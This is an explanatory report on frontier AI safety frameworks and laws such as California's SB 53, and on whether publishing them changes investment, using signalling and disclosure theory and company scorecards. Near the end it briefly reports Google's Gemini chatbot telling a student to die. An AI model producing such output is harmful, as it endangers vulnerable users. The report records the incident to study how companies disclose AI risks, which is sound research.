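# Published AI safety frameworks and their effects on investment and market behaviour

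## Safety frameworks and how AI companies are funded

An AI safety framework is a document in which a developer of advanced AI states which severe risks it tests its models for, the thresholds at which it acts, and the safeguards it then applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and several others followed, and California now requires the largest developers to publish one. Some developers also disclose company structures meant to protect a public mission from commercial pressure.

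The harms that safety frameworks address, such as biological attacks and large-scale hacking, would fall mostly on people who are neither the developer's investors nor its customers. If investors and customers still care about these harms and favour developers with better frameworks, publishing a framework gives a developer a commercial reason to be careful. If they instead choose developers based on capability claims, meaning public statements or demonstrations of what an AI system can do, the reason to be careful has to come from the law or from the convictions of the people in charge.

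### What a framework contains

Under most frameworks, if tests show that a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the developer applies certain safeguards before going further. The evaluation nonprofit METR compared the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common dangers they cover are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research itself. Nine define capability thresholds. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only eight set conditions for halting development.

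One clause of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), for example, covers chemical and biological weapons of known types. The threshold is a model that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain these weapons and use them with potentially catastrophic results. For such models, Anthropic undertakes to maintain or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers (automatic filters that block dangerous exchanges), exemptions from the filters for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

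Anthropic is less definite about how it decides that a model has crossed a threshold. It writes in the same policy that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations it will use to decide. METR describes examples from an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, such as uplift trials, which measure how much access to the model helps novices. Anthropic also tested how far the model could automate acquiring a pathogen, and scored its answers on a public biology benchmark.

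The governance part of a framework covers who reviews the company's safety work. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports explaining its reasoning on whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and aims to have outside experts review them. According to Anthropic's change log (2026), since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of its directors, can request such a review and must approve the reviewer.

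Anthropic publishes its own plan for addressing chemical and biological weapons risks alongside a more ambitious recommendation for the whole industry. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, whether by using the product or by stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt. An investor can learn from the clause which controls the company intends to run, but not the figures a valuation would need, such as how likely the controls are to fail, what they cost, or how long they might delay a release.

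OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds. The company does not release a model with a "High" capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" capability calls for safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It also reported significant advances in Astra's coding. Because the announcement was both a safety disclosure and a capability claim, it could have worried some readers and encouraged others to buy.

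### From voluntary policy to legal duty

METR proposed these policies in 2023, and Anthropic issued version 1.0 of its own on 19 September of that year. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, recounts that version 1.0 committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. This pledge had the clearest financial implications of anything in the early frameworks, since a company that pauses gives up sales while its rivals continue.

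The practice of publishing safety frameworks spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish them. Four more joined later. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025, and notes that most such risk management was still voluntary.

The frameworks then became longer, but companies weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 to separate what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It no longer commits to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its stated reason is a collective action problem: if one careful developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*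 (2026) grades nine companies and gave no framework better than a B−. It found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. The same companies, along with xAI, had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached.

California's deadline came first among the US states. Its act, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). *California SB 53* (2025), in the AGORA archive of AI legislation, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers", defined as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates. Such a developer must write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other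 things, the developer's thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights and handling of risks from models it uses only internally. The developer sets its own thresholds. The act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, except those made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and provides for civil penalties.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, will require large developers to implement, publish and adhere to a framework from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. New York copied these requirements from California, including the definition of catastrophic risk, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A third law, enacted by Illinois in 2026, goes further by requiring independent audits, which neither California nor New York requires, according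 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Act as adopted allowed the European Commission to enforce them from August 2026. Companies can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. METR quotes a passage of the code in which signatories undertake to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Signatories submit their safety framework to the EU's AI Office but need publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

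AI regulation is likely to change further, and could become stricter or looser. In November 2026 the Governor of California recommended that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not law. The federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), and a draft bill in Congress, reported in June 2026, would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

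Because of the legal duty, a developer may now have two documents. OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework and in May 2026 added a Frontier Governance Framework, which it says describes how its practices align with California's act and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary and deals with California's definitions in separate compliance documents. An investor who wants to know what a company must do, rather than what it hopes to do, should probably start with the compliance document, because the duty to comply applies most clearly there.

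### Who pays for frontier AI

Developers need very large sums before they can sell anything. Bengio and colleagues put developers' announced data centre investments at hundreds of billions of dollars. Several kinds of funder provide the money, and they do not all want the same thing.

Venture capital funds buy shares in companies not listed on a stock exchange, in funding rounds at a negotiated price. They profit if they can later sell for more, usually after a takeover or a listing. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states such as Singapore and the Gulf monarchies, buy in many of the same rounds and may want to establish their country in the AI industry as well as earn a return. Large investors of either kind can ask for documents and meetings before they commit, so they may already know most of what a published framework contains.

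Hyperscalers are the few companies that run very large cloud data centres. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. All three also sell computing power to the developers they have backed, so part of their investment comes back as payment for computing. When use of the developer's models grows, the hyperscaler gains on its stake and on its cloud sales, and a pause would hurt both. Google also competes directly with these developers through Google DeepMind.

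Lenders finance data centres and chips, often with loans secured by the equipment or by long contracts with the companies that will rent it. A lender earns only the agreed interest however well the model performs, and loses money if the borrower cannot pay. In theory, this should make lenders more attentive than shareholders to the risk of a rare disaster or a forced shutdown. But the borrower is often a data centre operator rather than the developer that wrote the framework, so the lender has only an indirect connection to the framework.

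Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have long been publicly traded, and they pay for much of their AI work with profits from other businesses, such as advertising and cloud services. Their shareholders fund AI indirectly and can sell their shares on any trading day.

Customers pay by subscription or by usage. Their payments reduce the need for outside capital and also help attract it, because investors look at sales growth when they value a company. Many customers can leave within a month, whereas a venture fund may have to hold its shares for years.

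### How a disclosure could reach a company's finances

A safety disclosure affects any of this money only if three things happen in turn. Investors or customers have to learn something new from it. They have to act on what they learn, by trading shares, changing the terms of a deal or switching products. Their action has to change the company's funding or revenue.

A published safety framework can fail to affect a company's funding for several reasons. Investors learn little from a framework if they already expected its contents, and once every large developer must publish one, having a framework no longer distinguishes a company from its rivals. Investors who believe what a framework says may still do nothing because they judge that the harm would fall on other people. If one fund declines to invest but another takes its place at the same price, the developer loses nothing. A fall in a listed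 company's share price does not reduce its cash, though it makes raising money through new shares more expensive and paying staff in stock less attractive.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice, that competitors took an interest in the practice after hearing this from candidates who had turned them down, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers. He calls these effects very strong but gives no figures, and the firmest part of his account concerns hiring, not sales or investment. He also writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. This is compatible with the effects he describes, but it suggests that customers did not always reward caution, or at least not soon enough to cover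 its cost.

### Event studies

For listed companies there is a standard way to test whether investors reacted to a piece of news. An event study measures how a share's price moved around the date of the news, beyond what the movement of the wider market explains. The part left over is the abnormal return:

AR = R − (α + β·R_m)

Here R is the share's return on the day and R_m is the market's return. β (beta) measures how strongly the share usually moves with the market, and α (alpha) is the return it tends to earn on a day when the market does not move. Researchers estimate both from a period before the event, often several months of daily prices.

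Suppose the market falls 1% on the day a company announces a new safety policy, and the company's shares fall 3%. If β is 1.5 and α is 0, the expected return is 0 + 1.5 × (−1%) = −1.5%. The abnormal return is −3% − (−1.5%) = −1.5%, so half of the fall in the company's shares was expected given the market's fall.

An abnormal return of −1.5% is unremarkable for a share whose abnormal returns on ordinary days have a standard deviation of 2%. Researchers therefore average over many events or companies, and may add up abnormal returns over several days in case the news leaked early or investors reacted slowly.

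The method needs a date when the news was new and little else happened, which safety disclosures often lack. California requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. Much safety information is therefore likely to reach investors on the same day as news about what the model can do, and researchers cannot separate the effects of the two from a single price movement.

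The effect on a share price may also be too small to detect. If AI models account for 5% of a listed company's value, news that cuts their value by a tenth should lower the share price by 0.5%, which normal daily price movements would easily hide. The largest technology companies also make up a good part of the market index, so news that moves all their share prices also moves the market return, R_m, which removes some of the effect from the abnormal return.

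Private companies have no daily share price. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private for most of the period since 2023, and outsiders saw a new valuation only when a funding round closed, often months after the last. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and no one could tell from the next round's valuation which of them, if any, had mattered to investors. Researchers studying private companies therefore have to look at the terms of investment deals, the prospectus a company files before it lists, surveys and experiments with investors, what customers buy, or the shares of listed companies that own a stake.

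## When theory says a safety disclosure should move money

Whether a safety framework should affect a company's funding depends on what investors can infer from it. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, mostly with job applicants, shopkeepers and company managers in mind. Their models lead to different conclusions about AI, largely because they rest on different assumptions about what it would cost a careless company to publish the same document as a careful company.

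### Costly signals

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can tell productive applicants from unproductive ones before hiring them. In his numerical example, an applicant is worth either 1 or 2 to the employer. Education does not change that value, but y units cost the less productive applicants y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants will not get y* units if 2 − y* is below 1, and the more productive ones will if 2 − y*/2 is above 1. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units therefore separates the two groups perfectly, because education costs the more productive applicants less. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer could not tell them apart.

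Suppose that keeping to a safety framework, with its tests, safeguards and delayed releases, costs a careless company 5 but a careful company only 1, because the careful company would do most of the work anyway. Investors pay a premium of 3 for a company they believe to be careful. The careful company publishes a framework and gains 3 − 1 = 2. The careless company would lose 5 − 3 = 2, so it does not publish, and investors are right to pay the premium for a company that does.

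If nobody can check whether companies comply, a careless company can publish a framework and ignore it. Publishing then costs careful and careless companies almost nothing, so both do it, and investors can't use a framework to tell them apart. If half of all companies are careful, investors will pay a premium of only 1.5 to each company that publishes.

Outsiders can partly verify real frameworks. If a careless company publishes one, it has a probability p of being exposed, which would cost it L in penalties and lost business. It will refrain from publishing only if p × L is more than the premium of 3. If L is 20, p has to exceed 15%. Independent audits, which Illinois requires, should raise p, and civil penalties like California's raise L.

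Spence also found outcomes in which everyone acquires a costly signal and employers learn nothing from it. If employers assume that applicants without education are unproductive, all applicants may acquire it, and employers never see evidence against their assumption. The same could happen with safety frameworks. If investors would distrust a large developer without a framework, every large developer has a reason to publish one, and investors still cannot tell which developers are careful.

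A signal also has to be available in the right amount. If Spence's applicants could buy only one or three units of education, one unit would not distinguish the more productive applicants from the less productive, and three would cost the more productive applicants more than they gained. AI developers may have a similar problem. Any company can publish a document cheaply, while pausing development as competitors continue may cost even a careful company more than investors would pay for it. The cost of outside testing probably falls between the two.

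Another weakness of pledges to pause as signals is that investors could reasonably take them as a sign of a weak model, since a company gives up least when it pledges to stop at a capability threshold it does not expect to reach.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that such talk can still carry some information. In their model, an informed sender sends a message to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. The sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. They also found that talk can be more informative when the sender and receiver want more similar things.

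For example, suppose the quality of a developer's safeguards is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Investors want to estimate it accurately, and the developer wants their estimate to be 0.1 too high. The developer would inflate any exact figure, but investors can trust a choice between two vague messages, "weak" for quality below 0.3 and "sound" for anything above. They would then estimate the quality at 0.15 or 0.65. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like an estimate of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no developer gains by sending the wrong message. If the developer wanted an overestimate of 0.25 or more, investors could learn nothing from its messages.

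According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sender can reveal everything if its interests coincide with the receiver's, but might as well send meaningless messages if their interests are directly opposed. A company selling shares is closer to the second case, because it wants a high price whatever the truth is. Any phrase that raised the price would soon appear in every company's framework.

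Repeated dealing may make safety disclosures more credible. Spence limited his model to people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But AI developers raise money repeatedly, and investors who catch one exaggerating can penalise it in the next funding round.

Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from settings where nothing discourages lying to settings where lying is impossible. Large developers' frameworks now fall between these extremes because California forbids materially false statements about compliance with them. The prohibition has most force where a framework is specific, since a vague promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" can hardly be false.

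### Silence as bad news

If sellers cannot lie but can stay silent, buyers should assume the worst about whatever they leave out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples. A box labelled as holding at least six apples must hold exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box without a label must be empty. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, likewise finds that buyers expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

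Suppose three developers have safety test results that would make the companies worth 10, 6 and 2 if investors knew them. If all three keep quiet, investors value each at the average, 6. The best developer therefore publishes its result to be valued at 10. The other two are worth 4 on average, so the middle one publishes to be valued at 6. Investors can then work out that the silent one is worth 2, so they learn all three values without any law requiring disclosure.

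Grossman's argument applies only to claims that buyers can check afterwards. A doctor who claims to be the best ulcer doctor in the world has disclosed nothing, because nobody can settle what "best" means. A developer that promises world-leading safety has disclosed about as little, for the same reason. A test score that outsiders can reproduce is more like a stated number of apples, which a buyer can check by counting.

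Verrecchia (1983) added a cost of disclosure, such as the harm from giving useful information to rivals. Managers then publish only news above a quality threshold, which falls as the cost falls, as Zhu explains in the slides *Verrecchia (1983)*. If publishing costs 3 in the example above, the best developer still publishes and keeps 10 − 3 = 7. The middle one would keep only 3 if it published, so it stays silent and is valued at the average of 4. According to *Discretionary Disclosure* (2001), Verrecchia later showed that the threshold is lower when the information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a company more. Better tests could therefore lead developers to publish more results.

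Dye (1985) considered investors who do not know whether a company has anything to disclose. Suppose three of six developers have not run a safety test and are worth 6 on average. The other three have run it and are worth 10, 6 and 2, and the two with the better results publish them. The four silent developers are worth 5 on average, so investors value the one with the bad result at 5 rather than 2. Investors in AI are often in this position, because frameworks such as Anthropic's leave open which tests the company will run. A developer may also avoid running a test because it fears the result.

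Investors must also agree on which results are good. A model that can find serious flaws in other people's software is both dangerous and valuable, and some investors would pay more after learning about it.

### From information to value

Once investors learn something, it can change what they pay through the cash they expect the company to earn, the risk they would bear, or their taste for owning careful companies. The simplest valuation formula, for a company that earns the same amount every year, is

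V = C / r

A constant yearly cash flow C that continues indefinitely is worth C/r, where r is the cost of capital, the yearly return investors require. A cash flow of 10 a year at 10% is worth 100. If a good framework leads investors to accept 9.8%, because they see less risk or like the company more, the value rises to about 102. If the framework delays releases and costs the company 5% of its cash flow, the value at 10% falls to 95. With both effects, the value is about 97. The cost of capital would have to fall to 9.5% to offset the delays.

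The cost of capital matters more for a growing company. If cash flow grows by 5% a year, the formula becomes C / (r − g), where g is the growth rate, and the fall from 10% to 9.8% adds about 4% to the value instead of 2%. But if delays reduce growth from 5% to 4.8%, they cancel the whole gain.

In standard finance theory, a risk raises the return investors require only if they cannot remove it by holding many different shares. An accident that would ruin a single developer therefore affects its value mainly by lowering expected cash flow. A company that would otherwise be worth 100 is worth only 90 if there is a 1% chance each year that an accident ends it before it pays out. If safeguards halved that chance, its value would rise to nearly 95. The increase could pay for substantial safeguards, if investors had reason to believe the two probabilities.

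The calculation includes only shareholders' own losses, and limited liability caps those at what they invested. An accident that costs the public a hundred times what the company is worth therefore costs shareholders no more than one that just bankrupts it, unless it is large enough to damage their other investments too.

Disclosure could also reduce the cost of capital even when investors don't care about safety. Buyers ask for a lower price when they suspect that other traders know more than they do. In *Essays on Disclosure*, Verrecchia recommends reducing this gap in knowledge as a starting point for a general theory of disclosure.

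### Selling shares or voting them

Investors who care about safety could refuse to hold shares in careless developers. Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled this strategy for polluting companies. If green investors avoid a polluter, its remaining shareholders each bear more of the risk, which they will accept only if the share price is lower. The lower price raises the polluter's cost of capital, and the company reforms if this costs it more than cleaning up would. With realistic figures, green investors would need more than 20% of all funds before any polluter reformed, but they had at most 10% at the time.

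Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, accept that this mechanism exists but calculate that its effect is tiny. They approximate the change in the cost of capital as

Δr ≈ MRP × V_D × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 − ρ²)

MRP is the market risk premium, the extra return that shares earn over safe assets. V_D is the avoided companies' share of the market's value, and γ is the fraction of wealth belonging to investors who avoid them. ρ is the correlation between the returns of avoided shares and other shares. For the United States, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023), in slides on the same work, set MRP at 6%, V_D at 27%, γ at 2% and ρ at 0.93, and get an effect of 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 of a percentage point. This would reduce the value of the company worth 100 to about 99.96. If investors with a third of all wealth avoided the shares, the effect would be 10.6 basis points,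 and the company would still be worth about 99. Berk and van Binsbergen think the effect would become significant only if such investors held over 80% of the market. They also found that shares rose by only 0.24% when they joined a leading index of socially responsible US companies, an effect they could not distinguish from zero.

The high correlation explains much of this result. Shares that move together are good substitutes, so other investors need little incentive to buy the ones someone else avoids. AI developers may have fewer close substitutes, but they would also be a smaller part of the market. If they made up 2% of it, with a correlation of only 0.6, the formula gives an effect of about 0.16 basis points. If their returns were also three times as volatile as the market's, the effect would rise to about 1.4 basis points.

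In a funding round, unlike a sale of existing shares, the money goes to the company. Berk and van Binsbergen still doubt that refusing to fund a profitable project achieves much, because other investors will fund it instead. They recommend funding valuable projects that would otherwise lose money. Their assumption that replacement money is plentiful seems less likely to hold for frontier AI, where few investors can supply the sums needed.

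Berk and van Binsbergen also favour using shareholder votes. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) explain why voting could work better than selling shares. In 1984 the chemical company DuPont chose to pollute rather than spend $19 million on incineration that would have prevented an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about 20% of DuPont, so incineration would have cost them $3.8 million. In the model, they would vote for it only if they valued a dollar of benefit to other people at more than about one cent. An investor with a diversified portfolio worth $500,000 would have lost 19 cents, so almost any concern for others would be enough.

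Divestment, or selling the shares, requires investors to care more about others than voting does. If every company faced DuPont's choice and no investor valued a dollar of benefit to others at more than 4 cents, nobody would divest and no company would clean up. Voting achieves the best outcome for society as long as most shareholders care at least slightly about others. If most do not care at all, voting achieves nothing and divestment becomes the better strategy, though it still doesn't achieve the best outcome.

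These conditions fit AI developers poorly. Broccardo and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot work in a private company whose owners do not want change, or where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Facebook. Founders who foresee such votes can write company rules that weaken them. A bidder could also buy a company whose shareholders had voted for caution and profit by dropping the policy. The model also assumes that everyone knows how large the harm is. The size of the harm from AI is disputed, although better disclosure would give shareholders more information to base a vote on.

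Even when investors can vote, they may not. Heath, Macciocchi and colleagues (2023) found that socially responsible funds chose better-behaved companies but did not significantly change how companies behaved. They also found little evidence that the funds tried to change companies' behaviour through shareholder proposals.

Broccardo and colleagues apply the same reasoning to boycotts by customers and workers. A boycott has more effect when a company cannot easily replace the people who leave. Highly qualified workers may be harder to replace than customers, which would fit Amodei's account of recruitment at Anthropic.

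### A proposal to govern AI through markets

Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, propose steering money toward safer AI developers through insurance, audits, purchasing standards and investor due diligence. All of these would rely on companies disclosing their risks in a standard form. They expect lower-risk developers to attract capital and win contracts, and competitors to follow, but they do not claim that markets alone can protect society.

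They calculate the risk-adjusted value of an AI investment as

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

An investment's value to a risk-averse investor can be written as E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) measures how uncertain it is, and λ is the investor's aversion to risk. With an expected return of 10, an uncertainty of 4 and λ at 0.5, the investment is worth 8. Safeguards that reduce the uncertainty to 3 raise its value to 8.5 if the expected return stays the same, and they still raise the value if they reduce the return by less than 0.5. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that E(X) leaves out harm to other people unless someone adds it. Without that addition, two models with the same expected return and uncertainty have the same value, even if one is far more dangerous to the public.

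Their theory also doesn't settle whether disclosure makes investors more willing to pay. They write λ as λ₀·e^(s·I), where I is the gap in knowledge between companies and investors, λ₀ is the investor's aversion to risk without that gap, and s can be positive or negative. Suppose λ₀ is 0.5 and disclosure reduces I from 1 to 0. If s is 0.5, ignorance had made investors too cautious, and the value of the investment in the example rises from about 6.7 to 8. If s is −0.5, ignorance had made them too bold, and the value falls from about 8.8 to 8. That correction could be good for society, but few companies would volunteer a disclosure that lowered what investors would pay.

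Spence's model supports the parts of the proposal that make cheating harder to get away with. Auditors increase the chance of exposure, and an insurer has its own money at stake when it judges a developer's risk. Standard measurements would also replace some of the vague claims that buyers in Grossman's model could not check. But if every developer could easily meet the standard, meeting it would again fail to distinguish safer developers from the rest.

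Tomei and colleagues illustrate investor pressure with the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and settlements and 55% of its market value. Investors demanded fuller disclosure of BP's liabilities and risks after the disaster, when the company itself was paying for much of the harm. Insurance also depends on liability, because an insurer will charge a developer for possible harm to others only if the developer would have to pay for it.

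Tomei and colleagues also estimate that 1% of large investors' assets is about $330 billion, compared with the $46 million that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy allocated to AI safety in 2023. They concede that the two are not directly comparable. A grant pays for new work, whereas buying a listed share from another investor mostly changes who owns it. By Berk and van Binsbergen's reasoning, even very large share purchases might do little for safety.

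### What each theory predicts

Several of these theories are compatible with a share price that does not move when a company publishes a framework. Researchers can better distinguish between these theories by comparing companies whose promises differ in cost, or by looking at what happens when a company withholds a result or breaks a promise.

| Theory | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Costly signals | Companies get better terms for commitments that a careless rival could not afford to copy. They lose the advantage if enforcement weakens. |
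| Cheap talk | Investors ignore fine differences between promises they cannot check, and respond at most to broad categories. |
| Silence as bad news | Investors mark down a developer that withholds a checkable result, so nearly all developers publish. |
| Costly or uncertain disclosure | Developers publish good results and withhold poor ones. A new duty to test and publish lowers the value of those that were hiding bad news. |
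| Expected cash flow | Value rises if a framework prevents losses or wins customers, and falls if it delays profitable releases. |
| Risk and information | More open companies have a lower cost of capital, even among investors with no concern for safety. |
| Avoiding shares | Careless developers pay more for capital as more investors avoid them, but the difference is very small while few do. |
| Shareholder votes | Companies with many diversified voting shareholders become more careful than those under a founder's control. |
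| Market governance | Once disclosure is standard, insurers, customers and investors offer better terms to developers with lower measured risk. |

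## Studies comparing what companies disclose with what they do

Investors can favour careful developers only if companies' disclosures differ and those differences match differences in conduct. Researchers have scored AI developers' frameworks and practices, matched securities filings to recorded AI incidents, and compared what companies claim about their AI with what they spend on it.

### Scores for frameworks and practices

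*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) scores the twelve frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. The researchers, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, adapted risk management practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each framework from 0 to 100% on each criterion and published their reasons with supporting quotations. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

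Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most developers could have promised much more without devising new provisions. The frameworks were weak on information an investor would need for a valuation. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and none published probabilities or severities for the dangers it had identified.

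Stelling and colleagues scored only the documents, so a careful company with a thin framework scores badly, and a company that breaks detailed promises can score well. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without a model card (a public summary of a model's properties and test results), although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest-scoring company was not among the five the researchers consider most advanced. One explanation they offer is that less advanced developers can publish ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. If so, some high scores reflect how easy the promises were to make rather than how careful the company is.

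Companies also changed their wording during the assessment. In February 2025 xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. By August it had replaced this commitment with a statement that it "may" give qualified outsiders unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind had set one threshold at roughly double the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, but later referred only to "historical rates". Neither company clearly justified its change, so investors cannot tell whether the policies were weakened or corrected.

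California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small compared with what investors might pay for a reputation for care. A premium of only 0.1% on a company worth $10 billion is $10 million, so most of the deterrent would have to come from lost business.

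The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their published documents. Staff at the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators, including safety tests, harmful incidents, treatment of whistleblowers and positions on legislation. Five of the nine companies also answered a questionnaire. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew, choosing their own weights for the indicators. On a scale where an A is worth 4.0, Anthropic averaged 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. The French developer Mistral came last with 0.33. At Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, the institute found that leaders' reassuring public messages diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It called stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". The institute could not check companies'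 official reports, so it had to assume they were truthful.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined whether sixteen companies had acted on eight commitments made in 2023 and 2024, which included testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting their weights. Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and awarded a point for each one where a company's own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had acted. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. A low score may mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

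All sixteen companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, and Wang and colleagues attribute this to market forces. Only Anthropic documented a programme for detecting insider threats, and eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, but the contrast suggests that companies publish capability claims with or without a pledge and need more pressure to publish evidence of safety.

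### How far the criteria shape the rankings

| Company | Framework score | Safety index (maximum 4.3) | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.66 | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.28 | 83% |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | 1.32 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind (Google for the White House commitments) | 20% | 2.01 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | – | 67% |
| xAI | 16% | 0.65 | – |
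| Nvidia | 16% | – | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | – | 43% |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the top two in all three assessments, but the order below them depends heavily on what the scorers count. Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind for its framework but well below it in the other two assessments. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework describes specific threat scenarios, whereas Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. Other scorers also give credit for research and published test results.

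The ranking also depends on the weights. If Stelling and colleagues had left out governance and averaged their other three groups, OpenAI would have led Anthropic by about 33% to 29%, and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, would have fallen from third place to fifth. The researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework.

Some points are weak evidence of effort. Companies averaged 92% on the White House commitment to label AI-made images and audio, partly because those that make neither received the points automatically. The scores also depended on judgement. Wang and colleagues had two people score every indicator separately, and the two agreed on 75.6% of indicators before discussion. Two people guessing at random, each saying "yes" about half the time, would agree on about 50%.

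The agreement between the scorecards is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the section on frameworks. An investor could reasonably use these scores to distinguish Anthropic from Cohere, but not to choose between Meta and Google DeepMind. None of the three assessments tested whether companies with higher scores cause less harm.

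### AI incidents and securities filings

Companies with shares listed in the United States must describe financially material risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A risk is financially material if a reasonable investor would consider it important, whether or not it harms anyone else. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines which AI harms appear in these filings.

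The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. A language model sorted the incidents into 24 risk types, such as privacy violations or disinformation, and then sorted the AI risks in 328 companies' filings into the same types. On a sample of 100 incidents, its labels agreed closely with a human's. For each incident, the researchers checked whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand, and whether it did so in its next regular filing or reported the incident separately. They could check both for 1,901 incidents.

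Two incidents from November 2024 illustrate the method. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already disclosed. Changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet disclosed no matching risk before or after.

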